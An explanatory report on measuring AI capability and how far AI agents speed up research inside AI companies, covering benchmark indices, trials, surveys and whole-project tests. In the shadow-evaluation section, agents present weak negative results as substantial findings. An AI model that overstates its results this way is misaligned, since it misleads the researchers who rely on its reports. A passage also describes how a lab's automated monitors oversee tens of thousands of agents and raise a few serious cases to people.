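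Epoch infers a task's difficulty from how AI models perform, whereas METR measures how long the task takes people. This makes a time horizon easier to interpret than a score of 150, but the horizon depends on whom METR times. On tasks taken from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders it hired to do the same work. If everyone METR timed had taken twice as long, every horizon would be twice as long, but horizons would still double at the same rate. The trend is therefore more robust than the claim that a model can do "two-hour tasks".

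### What the correlations support

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports that they do. Among 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, since newer models are better at almost everything. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly across models from several years even if they rank today's best models differently.

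The index also predicts time horizons, although METR's tasks were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of time horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, so the index accounts for 85% of the variation in log time horizon.

Single benchmarks usually did worse. The 18 with enough data had a median R² of 0.62, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had an R² of 0.75. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average. That is surprising for a coding benchmark, although some of these comparisons used very few models. Combining many tests seems to remove some of the quirks of each.

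This evidence supports using the index to rank models whose scores are far apart. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were both within 1.5 points of that score, too close to rank with confidence. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the width of Fable 5's interval equals about five and a half months of progress.

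The evidence also supports rough predictions. The fitted line predicts a time horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, and when Epoch launched the index, an extra 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of time horizon. But a forecaster can't infer that a model with 150 points is 15% better than one with 130, because Epoch chose both numbers. Separate evidence would also be needed to show that another 10 points will bring the same gain in research speed as the last 10.

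### Whether equal steps are equal

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point rise is equally "impressive" anywhere on it. Critics object that this equality comes from the curve Epoch assumed.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 27%, 50% and 73% on one benchmark. On the logistic curve, the two yearly gains in capability are equal, so progress is steady. On an S-shaped curve that leaves zero sharply and approaches 100% slowly, the second gain is 24% larger than the first, and progress seems to accelerate. On the mirror image of that curve, the second gain is 20% smaller. All three curves rank the models in the same order, and more than one may fit the benchmark data well.

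The effect is probably smaller with many overlapping benchmarks, because a score near the end of one benchmark's curve is often near the middle of another's. But the index assumes that all the benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. If each benchmark's curve could have a different and unknown shape, the scores would establish only the order of the models.

The objection weakens claims about "AI capability" itself more than it weakens forecasts of research speed. Suppose a forecaster fits coding uplift as a function of the index, and the index as a function of time. Stretching part of the scale changes both relationships, but the changes cancel when she combines them to get uplift over time. The shape she assumes for each relationship does matter when she extrapolates beyond the data, because a relationship that is straight on one version of the scale is curved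 on another.

The choice of benchmarks is another problem. Many of the older ones, such as HellaSwag, PIQA and TriviaQA, test common sense and general knowledge. Many of the newer ones test advanced mathematics or programming, though others cover writing and visual puzzles. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

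Suppose a model would score 150 on coding and mathematics and 130 on everything else. Its overall score is 140 if the two groups have equal weight, and 146 if coding and mathematics make up 80% of the weight. Shifting the mix towards coding and mathematics adds 6 points, or about five months of recent progress, without any change in the model. Models that took only the older tests would not get this increase, so the trend over time would steepen.

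Critics also point out that steady progress on the index is exponential progress in time horizon. In Ho and colleagues' fit,

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

where capability is in the original units. METR estimated a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, the gap between these two successive versions is larger than the gap between no ability at all and Opus 4.5. On the index, it is 5 points.

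Uncertainty also looks very different on the two scales. Ho and colleagues extended the index's trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is nearly 12 times the bottom, but it covers only about 16 points on the index.

We can't say whether AI ability is growing linearly or exponentially until we specify what the scale should be proportional to. A long task may just consist of several difficult steps, and the time people take may grow exponentially with difficulty. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this, because she can plot time horizon in hours or as a logarithm and get the same date for 20x coding uplift, provided that she correctly describes how time horizon relates to uplift.

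### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The choice of scale matters more for claims of acceleration. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models and found a break in April 2024, after which scores rose 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports an increase from about 8 points a year to about 15. But this first test was weak. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

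Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* adds that METR's time horizon showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The most careful evidence is in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares eight trends on four measures. It fits each trend to the early data, checks the trend's predictions for the next six months, then adds another observation and repeats the test. On three of these measures (the index, the logarithm of time horizon and a separate mathematics index), trends with an acceleration predicted better than a single straight line.

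The best predictions on these measures came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. With data up to September 2026, Epoch estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on its main index and other models gain 6.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, consists of unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code. It showed no acceleration.

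Critics reply that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. They calculate that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's task set similarly combines very short software actions with longer projects. A model that gets each step of a ten-step project right 90% of the time finishes 35% of such projects, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 60%. A steady gain in reliability could therefore look like an acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The mathematics index also combines a test from 2021 with several from late 2024 or after. Combining different tests may therefore have distorted all three measures that show an acceleration. WeirdML, the only measure that doesn't show one, is a single benchmark throughout.

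WeirdML can't settle the matter, though. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Models also get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not been training them for those conditions. The main index already gives each benchmark its own slope, so tests with steeper slopes shouldn't by themselves create an acceleration in it. Any false acceleration would have to come from the shape of the curve or from the changing mix of skills.

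The acceleration in coding and mathematics seems more likely to be real than an artefact, but its size is uncertain and it may not extend far beyond those fields. Epoch warns that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. For a forecast of AI research, the measures are better evidence about coding than about research taste.

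### Equal scores, different abilities

In Epoch's September 2026 data, GPT-5 scores 150.00 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.97, but they probably have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude do better on software and worse on mathematics than their general scores predict. The mathematics gap was under a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and larger for earlier models.

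To measure these differences, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. In Epoch's example, a model with a general score of 155 has a mathematics score of 160, meaning it does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, its mathematics is about four months ahead of its general ability.

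Individual benchmarks show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues used each model's capability to predict its scores and looked for large errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Most errors were smaller than these. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions had an average R² of 0.81.

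Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis in which Greg Burnham looked for the combinations of benchmarks on which models differ most. The first was general ability, and the second, which he named "Claudiness", was strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Together they explained most of the variation in scores, so even one extra number would describe models noticeably better.

The domain scores compare a model only with other language models, which limits their use in research forecasts. If every model were excellent at coding and poor at choosing experiments, all their domain scores could still look balanced. Epoch scales each field's scores to the same overall level, so a forecaster can't use them to learn whether AI as a whole is better at one field than another, which a laboratory's task profile depends on.

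Two upgrades worth the same number of points can therefore have very different effects. In the earlier example, AI helps Laboratory A only with coding. The laboratory would gain little from an upgrade that made coding even faster, but a lot from one that sped up its other work.

No benchmark in the index measures research taste directly. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 roughly matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. These results led Lifland to assume that AI's taste improves faster than he had thought, and they also influenced Halstead's estimates. But choosing a research programme whose value nobody can check for a year may be a different skill. Halstead also thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will hold back the Automated Coder, in which case rising technical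 scores might bring less uplift than before.

### Milestones instead of a score

Some critics would drop the combined number and instead ask whether AI has specific abilities. For AI research, these might include finding the fault in a failed training run without help, choosing the next experiment as well as a median researcher, and replacing the whole coding staff. Each milestone has a clear meaning, and the list shows differences between skills that an average would hide.

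Milestones are harder to extrapolate, because an AI system passes each one only once and may make a lot of progress between milestones. People can also disagree about whether it has passed one. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be secure against cybercriminals and insiders. When the AI Futures Project checked this prediction, it was unsure how to count a company's own AI agents. It thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own agents, but that they looked better if only the theft of their models counted.

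The forecasters used Epoch's index to assess another prediction, that China's leading developer would be about six months behind. The index gave a gap of about seven months. They needed a scale to measure the distance between two developers, and they need a milestone such as the Automated Coder to give a point on the scale practical meaning.

### From effective compute to the index

The AI Futures Model tracks the logarithm of effective compute and estimates the level at which the Automated Coder arrives. Since August 2026 it has displayed capability by default as a score on Epoch's index. The conversion is linear in the logarithm, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. The forecasters set the conversion by matching the current level of effective compute to 161 points and its current growth to 15 points a year.

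That number depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If it grows 13-fold a year, as in METR's simpler model, each tenfold increase raises the index by about 13.5 points. Ho and colleagues estimated part of the relationship more directly by comparing Meta's Llama models, which come in several sizes trained with the same methods. They found an average gain of about 9 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, with a range of about 7 to 11 across the three Llama families. At 9 points per tenfold increase, effective compute would have to grow around 40-fold a year to raise the index by 15 points a year.

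Relabelling a linear scale doesn't change the simulation's results, so the disagreement matters when forecasters bring in outside evidence. A gain of 10 points corresponds to 5.5 times as much effective compute on the first estimate and 12 times as much on the second. A linear scale also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally. Ho and colleagues warn that some algorithms may help more in larger ones, but they had too little data to check.

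The forecasters display the index partly because they find it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as one number that determines ability. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, 25 days later, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It made R1 by further training the same base model, largely through reinforcement learning. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch's index, and R1 scores 139.7.

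Effective compute can count such a gain as a software improvement. At 13.5 points per tenfold increase, R1's advantage is equivalent to roughly tripling training compute. But tripling training compute might improve a model fairly evenly across tasks, whereas reinforcement learning helps most where a computer can check the answer. A new model that gained its last few points from reinforcement learning could speed up coding more, and the choice of experiments less, than the AI Futures Model would predict from its score.

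## Which research tasks AI has sped up

By 2026, AI's clearest gains in research had come on tasks whose results a computer can check, which suit reinforcement learning. AI agents write code, make it faster and run experiments with it, while people still make most decisions about which research is worth doing. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies that measured their own work. Few of their measurements are the speedups that a task profile needs. Most count output, successes or reviewers' verdicts, so a forecaster has to infer the time saved from each.

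### Writing and optimising code

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

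The 52x is Anthropic's own figure, and it compares the running times of two programs rather than the time a person needs to write them, so it doesn't measure coding uplift. The human result can't convert it into a coding uplift either, because that result covers at most a day's work and a person might get much further in a month. Anthropic also warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. A company's main training code probably leaves far less room. The test is better evidence of change between models, since the starting code and the checks stay the same. In eleven months, Anthropic's models went from just below the skilled person's result to 13 times that result.

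Other groups have reported similar successes on tasks with a fixed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including Prime Intellect's report that its agents beat a human baseline at speeding up NanoGPT training. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, however, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, so success on such tasks may depend on how many easy improvements remain.

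Anthropic also uses a Claude judge to grade everyday coding sessions, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days, a speedup of roughly 8x to 12x on that problem, though the company presumably chose a case that went well.

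Independent evidence from ordinary software work points to smaller gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

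Not all of that increase came from AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of co-workers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46x. Two other statistical methods gave only 1.14x and 1.18x, neither clearly different from no effect, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Developers chose when to start using AI, so all of these estimates are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

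The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gains varied even within coding. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A laboratory with a lot of old code might therefore gain less from the same model than a new laboratory would.

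More code also doesn't mean proportionally more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have improved the releases, and some may have produced code still waiting for testing, review or a decision about whether to use it.

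### Running experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. Researchers were using coding agents more by then, but they also had many more chips, so it is unknown how much of the increase was due to AI.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to need less technical help from one another. Several teams that held office hours for debugging experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main support channels fell too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. These changes suggest that agents save time both for the researchers who used to ask questions and for the colleagues who answered them, but they don't provide a speedup factor.

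The company also counts how long its agents work. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in the research organisation. This measures input, so six hours spent on a failed approach count as much as six hours spent solving the problem.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in a research session. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher chose a step that led the work off course for a while. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

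Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher could have chosen a better next move, which favours the models. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

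In ordinary research, a researcher makes both good and bad choices. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of comparisons when she has chosen badly and 20% when she has chosen well, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if over two thirds of her choices were bad. But a model can speed up research even if its judgement is no better than hers overall. A researcher who can recognise a good suggestion could ask the model each time, ignore most of its answers and still avoid some detours.

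The test has weaknesses besides the choice of cases. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known result of the researcher's step with a predicted result for the model's. A Claude judge might also favor ideas that resemble its own, although it ruled against the models in about four out of five cases where the researcher had chosen well.

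Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a narrower skill than choosing a research programme. Anthropic says that Claude remains well behind people at choosing goals. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy of research tasks and found that every category had grown between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. This share may understate how much agents contribute to planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens (small pieces of text), and a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

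### Reviewing the work

Anthropic reports that as AI produces more code, human code review has become a new bottleneck, which it describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the company's codebase. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. A test on known bugs can't measure how many false alarms people would have had to deal with.

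He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests at the software company grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human review became less thorough. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. So people apparently did not get faster at careful review, and the company instead gave each change less of it. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and any code that has become harder to maintain. A forecaster could assign review a large speedup if the automated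 reviews are as good as the human ones they replaced. If they are worse, some of the apparent speedup is work the company has put off.

Research laboratories also have to supervise their agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Because people see so few of the flagged transcripts, the pace of supervision depends much more on the monitors than on how fast people read.

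### Whole projects

To take over an entire research project, an AI system must be able to make the decisions as well as do the work. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with a method they call shadow evaluation, in which they gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and researchers from the original teams graded the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues preferred these graders to anonymous conference reviewers, partly because conference decisions are erratic. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

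One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running costs, further credit for chips, and full access to the web. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the engineering. The graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

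The agents had sensible ideas at the start, some of them close to the original researchers' own first approaches. But they dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after 5 hours. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

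AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign the study. An AI system that can criticise research may still be unable to act on the criticism. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better AI researchers. But they can't tell whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

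Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who gave predictions expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. This did not happen, which is a reason to be cautious about where the agents' limits lie.

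Agents did much better on an open-ended project at Anthropic in April 2026, which was to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The company scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

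The score may explain much of the difference. An agent that can measure each attempt doesn't need good judgement to know that an idea has failed, and it can make up for poor choices by trying many ideas. Forecasters should therefore ask how much of a laboratory's research has such a score. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from the incremental work of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents are already very good at this. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier research depends on open-ended questions. If Anthropic is right, weak judgement limits progress less than the two rejected papers suggest, but someone still has to notice when improving the score no longer improves the model.

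OpenAI's data cover shorter tasks. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

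An intervention can take minutes or hours, so this share doesn't determine the speedup. A person who spends half an hour in total on an eight-hour task gets through such tasks 16 times as fast, but one who spends four hours gets through them only twice as fast. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may include much of the research that is hardest to judge.

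### One figure for automation

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements that would show outsiders how AI companies work. One, a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level automation scale. As Mint describes the scale, AI has no involvement at level 0. At level 3 it "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At level 5 it does everything from identifying a problem to deploying the solution with no human in the loop.

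Anthropic graded its work from internal records such as Slack messages. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3 itself. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area the company measured.

"Leads" describes how people and AI divide a task, not how much faster the task gets done. If the 26% took no human time and AI didn't help with anything else, Amdahl's law would give a researcher uplift of 1.35x. The true uplift could be higher, because AI also helps with level 3 work, or lower, because supervision takes time.

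The rise from under 1% to 26% may also make the underlying change look more abrupt than it was. If all the work that AI newly led had moved up from level 3, the average level would have risen by only about a quarter of a step. Tasks on which AI improved greatly without reaching level 4 would not count toward the 26%.

The figure also doesn't show which tasks AI leads. A company whose AI leads nearly all its coding and none of its planning could report the same 26% as one whose AI leads about a quarter of each, just as the two laboratories both reported 1.78x. Chan and colleagues propose that companies also record how researchers divide their time, which would help distinguish the two companies.

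AI can also lead work that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Such work may be valuable, but it raises the share of work that AI leads without speeding up the tasks researchers already did.

### Whether judgement is catching up

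AI's research judgement is improving, at least on Anthropic's test of choosing next steps. To catch up with AI's coding ability, it would have to improve faster, and no published measurement tracks both in the same unit. Rough comparisons with people suggest that the gap was still wide in mid-2026, and there is no good evidence that it was narrowing. Within a year, Anthropic's models surpassed what a skilled person can do in a day of optimising code. When choosing the next step, they still usually lost to researchers who had chosen well, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed mainly because they made poor decisions.

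Better access to companies may not settle the matter quickly. METR examined unpublished evidence at Anthropic in October 2026, and much of the evidence the company redacted from the resulting assessment had several plausible interpretations.

A single speedup figure stays accurate when each new model multiplies AI's speedup on every task by the same factor. Researchers would then divide their week as before. Reviewers would keep up with the extra code without reading it less carefully, and agents' papers would earn better grades as the agents' engineering improved. The software company's reviewers did not manage this, and Anthropic's review bottleneck suggests that its reviewers haven't either.

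| Step | Measured change | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising code | Training code made 3x faster in May 2025 and 52x faster in April 2026 | Anthropic, self-report. Same test for each model, but it doesn't measure time saved |
| Everyday coding | 1.46x as many pull requests per developer from AI use, within a total rise of 2.09x | He and colleagues, independent. Many developers, but one company outside AI research and no random assignment |
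| Releasing software | Up to 180% more coding activity, 30% more releases | Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Counts of activity and releases, which don't measure the software's value |
| Running experiments | Record number per experimenter in August 2026 | OpenAI, self-report. Growth in computing power explains an unknown part |
| Choosing the next step | Models won 51%, then 64%, where the researcher chose badly, and about 20% where she chose well | Anthropic, self-report. Small samples and an AI judge |
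| Reviewing code | Load per reviewer doubled, and human review fell from 89% to 68% of pull requests | He and colleagues, independent. Good data on who reviewed, weak data on quality |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | Over half of successes needed human intervention | OpenAI, self-report. An AI classifier, and no measure of human time |
| Whole projects | Agents did all the engineering, and graders rejected both papers | Kirgis and colleagues, independent. Expert graders, but only two questions, and the graders knew AI had written the papers |

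## Measuring the speedup inside AI companies

Adding up results from separate tasks doesn't give one speedup for a company, because the results are in different units, such as running time and merged pull requests. People have instead estimated the speedup by running randomised trials, surveying staff and counting how much code engineers produce. It is likely that the trials so far have understated AI's help, while the surveys have overstated it.

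### Randomised trials

In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

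Tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so the harder ones were unlikely to fall mostly in one group. Surveys and output counts don't balance task difficulty this way. But the slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, and Kwa attributes part of it to the developers' inexperience with AI.

A second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025, had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, a speedup of about 1.2x (1 ÷ 0.82), and the new ones took 4% less, a speedup of 1.04x. Kokotajlo took his lowest plausible value for coding uplift from this range. Both results are imprecise. For the returning developers, the confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, or from a 1.6x speedup to a slight slowdown.

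METR thinks these results are probably too low because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI were missing from the trial. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less by refusing to take part. Of the developers METR asked, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

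A few missing tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 4% less with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a speedup of about 2x. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the measured speedup is only 1.04x. METR considers the bias limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, but in this example one task in ten accounts for nearly all the time saved.

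*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates what the trial might have found without this selection. Using values that deliberately lean towards large gains, it raises the overall speedup from about 6% to about 20%. That is still far below Kokotajlo's median of 2x, though the estimate depends on how much AI helps with tasks that were not timed.

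Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the trial's estimate of AI's help was again too low. Developers who did other work while an agent ran struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR could pay developers more, run shorter trials, or assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. The last option would stop developers from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because the extra effort needed to complete tasks without AI keeps growing.

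Both trials measured coding uplift for open-source developers, and neither took place inside an AI company. Even if the results were perfectly accurate, a forecaster would still have to infer the uplift for researchers at such a company.

### Asking the staff

Within a few days, a company can survey the researchers a forecaster cares about. The rise from 1.25x to 4x that Kokotajlo extrapolated comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. According to the AI Futures Project, the 1.25x was the median in September 2025 among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the 4x, published in April 2026, was for Mythos Preview.

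A survey of 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6 gives an intermediate figure. According to a commenter on Redwood Research's post, answers ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. The sample is so small that leaving out one answer of 700% would lower the mean gain to about 115%.

The 4x figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. The company has since given the median as around 4x, the same as the geometric mean, so the switch from median to geometric mean can't explain the rise from 1.25x. The change in respondents could have affected the rise, though probably by making it look smaller. The 1.25x figure came from heavy users, who tend to report larger gains, so a cross-section of staff in September 2025 might have given a lower one. But an earlier survey of Anthropic's engineers and researchers found a self-reported gain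 of 50%, twice the 25% heavy users reported, so differences in the question or the respondents can evidently change such figures a lot.

Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4x, partly because many poll respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimated it at about 1.55x, with low confidence, and at 1.75x for research engineering alone. He complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll. If the uplift really were 4x, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

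METR (2026) ran a larger and more detailed survey between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, mostly outside the leading AI companies. METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI had made their work:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
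- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Someone who would have needed two months to do one month's work without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. The number of copies of themselves that respondents would have needed should be higher than the number of months, because several people have to coordinate and one faster person doesn't, but METR found no clear sign of this. Many respondents may have been reporting a general impression of AI's usefulness, which they turned into a slightly different number for each question.

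METR has other reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. Seven respondents claimed at least 10x on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI.

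The same survey gives a rough check on the growth rate in Kokotajlo's extrapolation. The median respondent estimated a speedup of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The gain over 1x grew from 0.3 to 1 in a year, doubling about every seven months, compared with about two months in the Anthropic surveys. The forecast for 2027 implies that the next doubling will take about 20 months. Respondents answered for 2025 from memory, and they were estimating the value of all their work rather than coding uplift. But the same people answered the same question for all three dates, which was not true of the Anthropic surveys.

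METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge the value of AI more accurately than the people using it.

### Time saved and value gained

Respondents in METR's survey also estimated how much faster AI made them, and the median estimate was 3x. METR had expected the estimates of speed to be higher than those of value, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

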